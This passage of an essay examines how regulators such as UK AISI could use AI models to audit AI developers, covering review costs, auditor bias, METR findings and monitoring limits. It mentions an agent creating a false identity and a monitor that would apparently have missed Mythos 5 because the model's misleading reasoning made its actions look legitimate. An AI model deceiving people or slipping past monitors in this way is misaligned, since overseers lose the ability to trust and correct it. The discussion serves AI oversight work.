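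Using a model of a given capability has also become much cheaper. Researchers at Stanford University estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge had fallen from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A task that is too expensive for a public body may therefore cost very little two years later.

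Anthropic's search for incidents shows the scale at which AI can review records. After missing the January case, the company widened its search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person working full-time, at one minute per record, would have needed about 85 years to review them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A regulator with a legal right to the records could run the same search itself.

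UK AISI already uses AI in its investigations. For the October study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 acted as the auditor in 100 detailed scenarios written by an automated process. The institute had reviewed the 122 runs from July using automated scanning alongside expert readers. It has also used frontier models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform, and published an account of that exercise on 7 July, three weeks before it discovered the incident. The AI had been looking for misconfigured settings, whereas the open internet connection was a deliberate choice that people had not reconsidered.

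AI may help least with deciding what to look for. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This weakness may not last, since METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. For now, an office that replaced its experts with AI would probably run many tests without noticing that they were the wrong ones.

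Using a developer's model to check that developer is also a concern. Opus 5 was the auditor for all the simulated challenges and one of the eight models tested. It might fail to flag behaviour that it shares with other Claude models. The institute could check for this by repeating some of the work with another company's model as auditor, which would cost little compared with hiring more staff.

A public body that wanted complete independence could run open models on its own computers. If those models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, their time horizons are only a quarter to a half as long, at the growth rate METR reports. That may be adequate for reading logs.

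### Unreleased models

Developers can use their best models before anyone else. If a company has a model for three months before release, its researchers have had a tool with almost twice the time horizon of anything a regulator could buy, assuming METR's trend holds inside companies too. Regulators still get some benefit from AI, because checking work is usually easier than doing it. An older model can often spot that an agent has created a false identity even if it couldn't have planned the deception itself.

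A regulator with an older model and fewer records is less likely to cope with an agent that gives misleading explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. If a company's monitor can be fooled, the regulator has little reason to expect its own to do better.

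The larger problem is that a regulator may not know how far ahead the unreleased models are. METR spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

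Readers cannot fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding it from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a government office that has to decide how soon to replace its tests.
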